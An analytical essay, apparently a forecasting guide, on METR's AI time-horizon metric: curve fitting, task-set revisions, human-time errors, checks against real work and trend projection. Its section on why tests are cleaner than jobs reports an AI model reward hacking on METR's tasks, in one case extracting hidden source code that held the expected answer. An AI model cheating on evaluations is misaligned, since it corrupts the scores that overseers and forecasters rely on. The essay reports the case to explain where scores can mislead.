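The curves have the same 50% horizon by construction, but the halving curve gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 25. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the logistic with exponential decay on real data from a set of mathematical programming problems. The model rankings matched closely, and the horizons were of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats the results as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the choice of problems and human baseline.

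The 80% horizon is the weaker of METR's two numbers for another reason. METR fits the whole curve with two parameters, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can get a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon, even if it does no worse on short tasks. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) acknowledges this and says a more flexible curve would be better, but that the 80% figure was "kind of an afterthought". Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

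Horizons at higher reliability levels are even harder to measure. Extending GPT-5's logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds, but this estimate is nearly worthless. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### What a two-hour horizon means

The two hours in a two-hour horizon describe how hard a task is for a person, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go.

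A 50% time horizon of two hours does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives such a model the same kind of two-hour task every day may therefore find that it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

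METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times know nothing about the project beforehand, much like a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the code might do the same job much faster, so METR thinks its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need in their normal job.

A "task" also has to be one coherent piece of work. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems takes a thousand hours, but METR counts it as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems could be split among a thousand people. A better example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

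The horizon applies to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and software were 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. A critic writing in Transformer, a news site about AI, considers this weak support for the original trend. Annotators had guessed many of the human times, and AI companies train heavily for all these benchmarks, so the same errors could affect the trend in every domain.

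In some areas human time isn't a useful guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. Mertens and colleagues later found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A horizon in minutes could still be calculated from such data, but it would help little in predicting which tasks the model can do.

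### How the measurements changed

In March 2025 METR reported that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original task set in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on.

| | March 2025 version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
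| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed on people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time, whole period | 196 days | 196 days (using old figures for the earliest models) |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The shorter recent doubling times in version 1.1 come from new estimates for existing models, not from improvements in those models. METR's estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but this had a much smaller effect. Comparisons between published horizons are therefore more reliable when both come from the same version.

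Adding more long tasks narrowed the confidence intervals for strong models, but they remained wide. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 went from 289 minutes (95% confidence interval 110 to 1,268) to 320 minutes (170 to 729) in version 1.1. However, only five of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and the interval does not account for uncertainty in the estimated times for the other 26.

By spring 2026 the best models could do most of the tasks, which left too few failures to fix the point on the curve where a model succeeds half the time. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the curve-fitting had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. The same month, Cotra, who had joined METR, reported that the interval around Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.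 Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time.

On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The longest tasks in the suite took people about 30 hours. The data could still show that a model's horizon was longer than 16 hours, but not whether it was 20 hours or 60.

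In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new task set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report as finding that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the frontier horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The human completion times in the new set are mostly estimates. The report also uses a second measure, MCI, which has its own modelling method.

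The 3.6-month figure is better evidence that growth has stayed fast than that it has sped up or slowed down. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original graph's doubling time as four months, but the original long-run figure was seven months, and four is closer to version 1.1's rate since 2023. At about 110 days, 3.6 months is longer than the 89 days that version 1.1 gave for the period since 2024, but the task sets differ too much for this to show a slowdown.

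Longer tasks also make the horizon harder to interpret, because many of them may be collections of shorter tasks. Cotra points out that a one-hour job, such as fixing one failing test, is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long software project divides fairly easily. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the individual tasks. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

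One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the time one person would need. A project that takes one person a year but a team two weeks would count as two weeks long. This would better reflect the difficulty that comes from having to do steps in order, but timing whole teams would cost even more than timing individuals.

### Does human time track difficulty for AI?

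METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using the 228 tasks in version 1.1 and results for 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line relating the logarithm of human time to AI difficulty with a flexible curve shared by all 26 models. In a second analysis, they also estimated each task's difficulty separately, allowing similar tasks to be unusually hard or easy together.

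The curve relating task length to difficulty for AI was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was not much harder than a 3-minute one. On METR's graph, the rise from 3 minutes to 30 is the same size as the rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the first is much easier to achieve, since a model that can do some of the tasks in the flat region needs to improve only a little to do most of them.

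A more flexible curve will always fit existing data better, so they tested it on tasks they had left out when fitting it. They divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four groups and predicted results in the fifth, repeating this for each group. Both their methods were more accurate than a version of METR's on all 12 measures. METR had tried flexible curves without success, probably because it fitted a separate one for each model and so had much less data for each curve.

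Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same results. The finding therefore weakens claims about how much models improved in 2023 and 2024 more than it changes estimates of current horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After they stretched and shifted this ability scale to match METR's, the two agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than METR's horizons agreed with Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons. METR's graph therefore tracks ability on these tasks very well, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. It is more reliable for ranking models or following their progress than for determining which jobs a model can do.

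The data also contain less information than the same number of independent runs would. If all runs were independent, as METR's basic formula implies, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. When a model fails a task once, it will probably fail it again, so six runs on one task give researchers much less information than one run on each of six tasks.

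Nguyen and Fithian's favourable overall verdict depends on their assumptions that METR's tasks are representative and that the human times are accurate. They also warn that the straight line may not continue beyond the tasks they studied. If tasks that take humans between one day and one week are about equally hard for AI, a model could cross that range after a small improvement, and its horizon would appear to jump. The November task set extends into this range.

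The mix of tasks also affects the result. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that many of the tasks lasting a few hours were cybersecurity contests, which involve breaking into a deliberately insecure system. A developer could have raised its model's horizon by training on such contests. The original set had only six tasks between two and four hours, according to a discussion of the post, so a few extra successes could change the result a lot. However, replacing the logistic curve with other reasonable curves still gave an exponential trend.

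### Errors in the human times

METR treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results without this assumption, allowing for tasks with few attempts, failed attempts and estimated times.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a model with a measured horizon of 40 hours could have a true horizon as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

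Both results can be true because the growth rate depends on the ratios between horizons. Suppose METR's professionals all work 2.3 times as fast as the people a reader has in mind. Every task then takes those people 2.3 times as long, so every model's horizon is 2.3 times as long too. On a graph with a logarithmic scale, the whole line moves up without getting steeper. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling the error equals a little over four months of progress.

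Failed attempts are a more definite problem. METR averages only the successful times, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because a person who gave up after six hours would presumably have needed longer than that to finish. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR describes a bias in the opposite direction, in which its newcomers are slower than experienced staff would be, but nobody has measured that bias well enough to say which is larger.

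The most serious possibility, still untested, is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. If so, they would have finished faster than its other contractors, and the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones. This would underestimate recent models' horizons more than older models', and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

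The same reasoning applies to the November task set, where most of the times are estimates. If the estimators were wrong by the same factor on every task, the doubling time would not change. But if they overestimated week-long tasks by a larger factor than day-long ones, the trend would look too fast, and more testing of the AIs would not reveal the error.

### Estimating horizons for untested models

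METR doesn't test every important model. Its list of recent models without a horizon in spring 2026 included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, and it warns readers not to treat its graph as a complete record. Forecasters who need a number for such a model can estimate one from a capability index. As Ho and colleagues did, they fit a line to the models that have both an index score and a measured horizon:

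log₂(horizon) = a + b × index score.

They then put the untested model's index score into the formula. Because the left side is a logarithm, each additional point on the index multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

With five ECI points to a doubling, as at the index's launch, and GPT-5 (ECI 150, and 138 minutes in METR's first version) as the starting point, the rough rule is

horizon = 138 minutes × 2^((ECI − 150)/5).

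For OpenAI's o3, with an ECI of 147, the rule gives 91 minutes, and METR had measured 94. This is a weak test because o3's score is so close to GPT-5's. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169, is a harder test. The rule gives 138 × 2^3.8 minutes, or about 32 hours. Starting from GPT-5's revised horizon of 214 minutes gives about 50 hours. METR's result of roughly a working week lies between the two, which is encouraging for a rule from a year earlier.

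Small changes in the inputs would have produced a much less impressive match. Epoch AI's earlier score for Astra was 166, which gives only 21 hours with the original starting point. The slope matters even more as models move away from the ones used to fit the line:

| ECI points per doubling | GPT-6 Astra (169) | Claude Fable 5.2 (174) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62 hours | 147 hours |
| 5 | 32 hours | 64 hours |
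| 6 | 21 hours | 37 hours |

An error of one point in the slope changes o3's estimate by at most about 10 minutes, but for Fable 5.2 it is the difference between one working week and nearly four. A good fit among tested models is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is accurate for a model well above them, and the models that lack a measurement are usually new.

A general index can also hide the skill that METR tests. Claude Fable 5.1 is weaker than GPT-6 Astra overall but stronger at software engineering. The rule would therefore give Fable a horizon about 24% shorter than Astra's using Epoch AI's general scores, but about 50% longer using its software scores. An index made up mostly of software tasks should work better, provided the forecaster refits the line to it.

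Estimated horizons can then distort the evidence. If a forecaster adds ten of them to METR's graph, the points will look more orderly than real measurements would, because every estimate lies exactly on the fitted line. The forecaster will also seem to have two independent signs of progress, a rising index and a rising horizon, when the horizon was calculated from the index. Forecasters should therefore mark estimated horizons clearly, give them wide intervals, and leave them out when calculating a doubling time or checking whether the index still predicts what METR measures.

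## Checking scores against real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that marks the result, while most paid work has neither. Researchers call the extent to which a result holds outside the test its external validity. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, raised this problem. It notes that models of the time could not reliably do fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that the real-world effect of their rising abilities was unclear. Many people who share the time-horizon graph nonetheless imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

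### Why tests are cleaner than jobs

Benchmark designers need a quick and cheap way to mark answers. That rules out much ordinary work, including vague requests, code that colleagues must maintain for years, and decisions whose results take months to appear. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks.

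Training probably widens the gap between test scores and real performance. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can check the answer, so developers improve models fastest on the kinds of task that benchmarks can include. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. If real performance always trailed test performance by the same factor, a forecaster would only need to move the predicted dates back, but if the gap is growing, the test trend also overstates how fast real performance is improving.

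Reward hacking can also inflate a score. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs that involved cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

### Marking the same work by hand

The simplest check is to have a person mark the same tasks instead of a program. In August 2025 METR published a small study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The model's code passed all the tests 38% of the time. When METR reviewed the code by hand, none of it was ready to add to the projects. Even the code that passed needed 26 minutes of further work on average, about a third of the time a person had needed for the whole task. Typical faults were missing documentation,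 too few new tests and code that would be hard to maintain.

In March 2026, METR did a larger check with SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding tasks from open-source projects. It asked maintainers, who decide what code goes into a project, to judge AI solutions that had passed the automatic tests. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for maintainers also rejecting some good human work. Part of the difference arises because the AI couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor would. The solutions also came from 2024 and 2025 agents. Newer models may write tidier code, so forecasters shouldn't halve a 2026 score without a fresh check.

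### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, are benchmarks from autumn 2025 based on work that someone would pay for. Both use human graders throughout.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, which professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work | 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients |
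| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours (median 11.5) |
| What graders decide | Whether the AI's work is better than, as good as or worse than a professional's | Whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work |
| Best result at launch | 47.6% as good or better (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% acceptable (Manus, an AI agent) |

The launch results for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out about a month apart in late 2025 and differ almost twentyfold. GDPval gave good evidence that AI matched professionals about half the time, while the Remote Labor Index gave good evidence that it could do one freelance project in forty. A GDPval task comes with full instructions and any reference files, and the product is usually a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. The Remote Labor Index includes video, animation, architecture and game development projects, which can fail because one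 file won't open or one scene is missing.

GDPval scores then rose quickly, and by December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. All these results predate the 2026 models, so they show how much the choice of tasks matters but aren't usable as estimates of what current systems can do. GDPval also leaves out the parts of a job that come before and after the document, such as finding out what the client wants and revising a draft after a meeting.

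### Timing people with and without AI

A trial can measure whether AI makes real workers faster without anyone grading the AI's output. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Surveys about time saved, which are much cheaper than trials, therefore deserve little weight on their own.

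METR started a follow-up later in 2025. In the raw data, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models speed developers up and that the true effect was probably larger than in the raw data. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, because they expected AI to help with that work.

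Suppose AI saves a developer 60% of the time on half of their tasks and 10% on the other half, and all the tasks are equally long. The true saving is 35%. If the developer leaves the first half out of the trial to avoid having to do those tasks without AI, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

Developers also began running several agents at once. Someone who finishes three tasks in parallel in two hours may record two hours for each, although each took only 40 minutes of their time on average. As AI improves, it also becomes harder to find people willing to work without it. METR now considers this type of trial unreliable and is exploring alternatives, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

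### Tasks that need judgment

Some work, such as choosing a research direction, gives no quick signal of success. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. On a separate open-ended research task, the same model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

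METR has since used more tasks of this kind. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a contest to train a small language model quickly, which a computer can score, and on a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results are easy to check, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

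In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, METR staff considered none of these evaluations useful, yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both results can be true if an evaluation can clear the bar without being worth using. In that case, the staff's view of usefulness is the better guide to what the models can contribute now, while the change in ratings is the better guide to the direction of progress. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

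In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a different design, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave AI agents the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with thousands of dollars for computing and six days to write their own papers. The original authors then reviewed the results. Using unpublished papers keeps the answers out of the training data, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

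The reviewers unambiguously rejected both papers. Some of the agents' proposed directions impressed them, but the agents quickly dropped these ideas based on poor or synthetic data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half the budget for AI use unspent. Their own automated reviews found many of the problems that the experts later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

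Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written both papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems and disclose that some members of their team have a known position in the debate about explosive AI progress. A commenter adds that budgeting and deciding when to move on depend partly on the software around the model. If so, better software could fix some of these failures without a better model.

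*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 essay by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who also co-wrote the paper, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The shadow evaluations and METR's tests are good evidence that a gap exists, but it is much harder to establish whether it is growing. METR's ratings suggest that models are improving on open-ended work too, so the gap grows only if they improve faster on verifiable work, and there is no common unit for comparing the two rates.

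### Companies' records of their own use

AI companies can see which tasks their staff give to agents and what happens next. OpenAI has published the most detail. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

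In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), has figures for work without human help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows of this table. The last two rows come from drawing the type of curve METR uses through those rates, with the logarithmic midpoint of each range as the task length.

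| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months while the 80% horizon hardly moved, because success rates rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% horizons are also much shorter than the tasks used to estimate them, so they are sensitive to small changes in the success rates. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, but the 50% horizon would rise by only 5 minutes.

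OpenAI warns that its mix of tasks changed, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the improvement. Its staff also complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgment, but they still value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, though running time is a poor measure of the quality of the work.

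Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings, so this percentage is not comparable with OpenAI's. Outsiders can't check much of Anthropic's evidence. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

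### Naam's comparison

Naam uses the company records to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He divides time horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index by the horizons he finds in OpenAI's and Google's data, all at 80% success. When he matches each company's records with an estimate for the corresponding model, the ratio is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. For the most capable model on 1 September, the index-based estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also argues that the gap is widening every month.

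The ratio of 33 implies a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours (33 times 12 minutes), which is believable. METR's 50% horizon for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, and if Astra's curve is as steep as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is about 7 hours. The 26.7-hour estimate is harder to believe because, with the same steepness, it would imply a 50% horizon of about 146 hours, more than three times what METR found for Astra two months later.

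One of the three objections Naam records is that the index may not be the ideal measure. This is a serious problem for the ratio of 133, because estimated horizons are so sensitive to the fitted slope. It hardly affects the ratio of 33, because METR's own measurement gives nearly the same result.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. That would also matter mainly for the larger ratios, which can compare one company's records with another company's model. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has not released anything as detailed as OpenAI's, and he urges it to release data in that detail.

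The objection about impossible tasks is the most damaging. Researchers sometimes give an agent a job that nobody could finish, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. METR tries to remove such tasks from its tests. If 15% of the tasks in a company's records are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, that divides the 80% horizon by about five and a half but shortens the 50% horizon by only about a third. If 20% of the tasks are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

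The 50% horizons are therefore a better basis for comparison. METR's horizon of one working week is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October figures, so the gap is smaller but still large. Different measures of human time might explain much of it. METR times newcomers, and on a few issues from its own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time an OpenAI researcher would need, a 40-hour task on METR's scale could take 2 to 8 hours on OpenAI's. The errors in METR's recorded times that ErnestScribbler examined could widen or narrow the gap by another factor of 2.3.

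Other biases could hide a larger gap. Researchers presumably avoid giving agents work that looks hopeless, and an AI classifier may accept results that a colleague would call slop. Naam's conclusion that agents reliably finish only short research tasks without help is well supported, and according to Newsroom America, OpenAI itself found that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. The exact ratio is not well supported. Naam's claim that progress is much slower inside companies depends on measuring horizons at an 80% success rate. At 50%, OpenAI's horizon doubled in five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months.

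Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, which is a further reason not to read the ratios literally. If company tasks behave similarly, a small improvement could move an 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and close much of the apparent gap at once.

### How far to discount a score

1. **Check who marked the work.** If a program did, look for a study in which people from the field reviewed the same output. For coding agents up to late 2025, expect them to reject about half of what passed.
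2. **Check whose time the human times describe.** Going from a newcomer's hours to an insider's can divide a horizon by 5 or more.
3. **Find the missing tasks.** Ask how the testers treated cheating, impossible tasks, uncertain outcomes and runs in which a person stepped in.
4. **Use the 50% figure for comparisons.** Rely on 80% or 99% only if someone measured success on tasks short enough to show it.
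5. **Match the score to the forecast.** A test of an agent working alone is poor evidence about how much faster a team works with AI, and the reverse is also true.
6. **Don't apply a discount from coding to work that needs judgment.** Look for direct evidence, and widen the forecast's range if there is none.
7. **Convert the discount into time.** Dividing a horizon by 5 removes 2.3 doublings and dividing it by 33 removes 5. At 3.6 months per doubling, this moves a forecast date back by about 8 or 18 months, provided the gap stays constant.

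## Fitting a trend and projecting it

Forecasters need a growth rate to convert a discount into months or to extend a graph into the future. To estimate it, they choose a measure, decide which models count as the frontier, pick a start date and a type of curve, fit the curve, and state how uncertain the result is. The early choices often change the result by more than its reported statistical error.

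### Choosing the data

Whether progress appears to have sped up can depend on the measure used. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared four measures of the same models: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML. The first three had sped up since 2023, but the WeirdML index had followed one straight line, so someone forecasting from it alone would have projected steady progress. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't aimed recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. The WeirdML index also had only about a year of data from before the other three sped up.

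Most analysts define the frontier as the models that set a record when they came out. Epoch AI also tried using only the main numbered releases from three large developers, and tried giving the frontier a value for every day. One daily version draws a straight line between records, so that a company doesn't appear to progress faster just because it releases small updates more often. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with each method.

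Analysts need to take extra care when dating unreleased models. Suppose an analyst dates older models by their public release but the newest ones by when their developer first had them, two months before release. Fourteen months of progress will then look like twelve, and a true speed-up of 1.6 times will look like one of 1.9 times.

The start date can affect a projection more than anything else. In February 2026, shortly before METR corrected its curve-fitting, akimakimov listed doubling times for METR's time horizon in *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal blog. The last column extends each rate for two years.

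| Models included | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 183 days | 16-fold |
| From 2023 | 123 days | 61-fold |
| From 2024 | 100 days | About 160-fold |
| Last six months | 45.5 days | About 68,000-fold |

A trend fitted over a long window averages over periods when developers built models differently, while a short window may contain so few models that one lucky result can set the slope. It is best to choose the start date for a reason outside the data, such as the arrival of reasoning models (trained to work through intermediate steps before answering), and to report the result for at least one other window.

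### Choosing the curve

The next table projects four types of curve two years ahead. Each starts at a horizon of about 16 hours, with an initial doubling time of 3.6 months, as in METR's November 2026 update.

| Curve | Rule | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds the same number of hours every month | 90 hours |
| S-shaped | Grows exponentially at first, then levels off at 1,000 hours | 620 hours |
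| Exponential | Doubles every 3.6 months | 1,600 hours |
| Faster than exponential | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 22,000 hours |

The last curve reaches infinity after 36 months, so it can't hold for long. People propose such curves because an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks may need little additional ability to do so over several months.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. But a curve can fit the past well and predict badly, especially if it has many parameters. Epoch AI therefore fitted each of eight curves to the early AI models, measured its error in predicting the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the process. It also checked whether removing any single observation would change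 which curve predicted best.

For the three measures that had sped up, two separate lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. Several other accelerating curves did about as well on each individual measure, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. Its main test also extended only six months ahead. Curves that are nearly indistinguishable over six months can differ more than tenfold after two years, as the exponential and the faster curve in the table do.

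A straight line on an index could also be partly an artefact. In the forum posts *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) points out that people design benchmarks in reaction to the models available at the time, which might make an index built from those benchmarks tend towards a straight line.

### Why an S-curve's ceiling is invisible from below

Growth in the time horizon may well slow down eventually, which makes an S-curve attractive. The usual formula is

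h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where L is the ceiling, m is the date at which the curve is halfway up, and k is the early growth rate. Long before the halfway date, the exponential term is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula becomes

h(t) ≈ L e^(−km) × e^(kt).

This is an ordinary exponential. Early data can show the growth rate k and the product L e^(−km), but they can't show the ceiling L and the halfway date m separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the halfway date one doubling time later leaves the early curve unchanged.

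For example, consider two S-curves with the same early growth but ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000 hours. When an exponential with that early growth reaches 16 hours, the S-curves are at 15.7 and 16.0 hours, a difference of 1.4%. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so measurements this imprecise could not distinguish the curves. If the exponential doubles every 3.6 months, the S-curves would be at about 620 and 1,400 hours two years later. METR gives the same reason for not fitting S-curves to its horizons, and adds that it has seen no sign of growth slowing.

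The ceiling for a benchmark percentage is known in advance to be 100%, or a little less if the answer key has errors, so forecasters only have to use the data to estimate the growth rate and the date when scores reach half the ceiling. A forecaster who wants to set a ceiling on a time horizon needs a reason from outside the data, such as a limit on the supply of chips.

### A worked projection

If the horizon is H now and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

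H × 2^(t/d).

If H is 16 hours, the longest horizon METR thought its version 1.1 tasks could measure reliably, then two years at the old rate of one doubling every seven months gives 3.4 doublings and a horizon of about 170 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. One doubling every 3.6 months gives 6.7 doublings over the same period and a horizon of about 1,600 hours, or about 40 working weeks.

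Errors in METR's human times could make the starting level wrong by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date of any milestone by about four months at the faster growth rate and about eight at the slower one. An error in the growth rate moves the date much more. A horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, is seven doublings above 16 hours. The trend reaches it in 25 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and in 49 months if it doubles every seven.

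Choosing between these two rates shifts the forecast date by 3.4 months for every remaining doubling. The growth rate therefore matters more than the starting level for any target more than about 1.3 doublings away. In forecasts for the next few months, the starting level accounts for most of the error.

The starting level also matters more if the question asks how long the horizon will be on a given date. If the starting level is off by a factor of 2.3, the projection is off by the same factor, so the 1,600 hours could be anything from 700 to 3,700. Where possible, it is safer to ask when a model will reach a given level.

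### What a confidence interval leaves out

Ho and colleagues, who devised the method behind the ECI, published a three-year projection. They estimated that frontier models were gaining 0.55 units a year on their original scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year on Epoch AI's present scale. Extending this trend to October 2028 gave a score of around 4.4, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They converted the projection into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

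These weeks are probably not working weeks. The paper's conversion formula,

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × score − 4.58),

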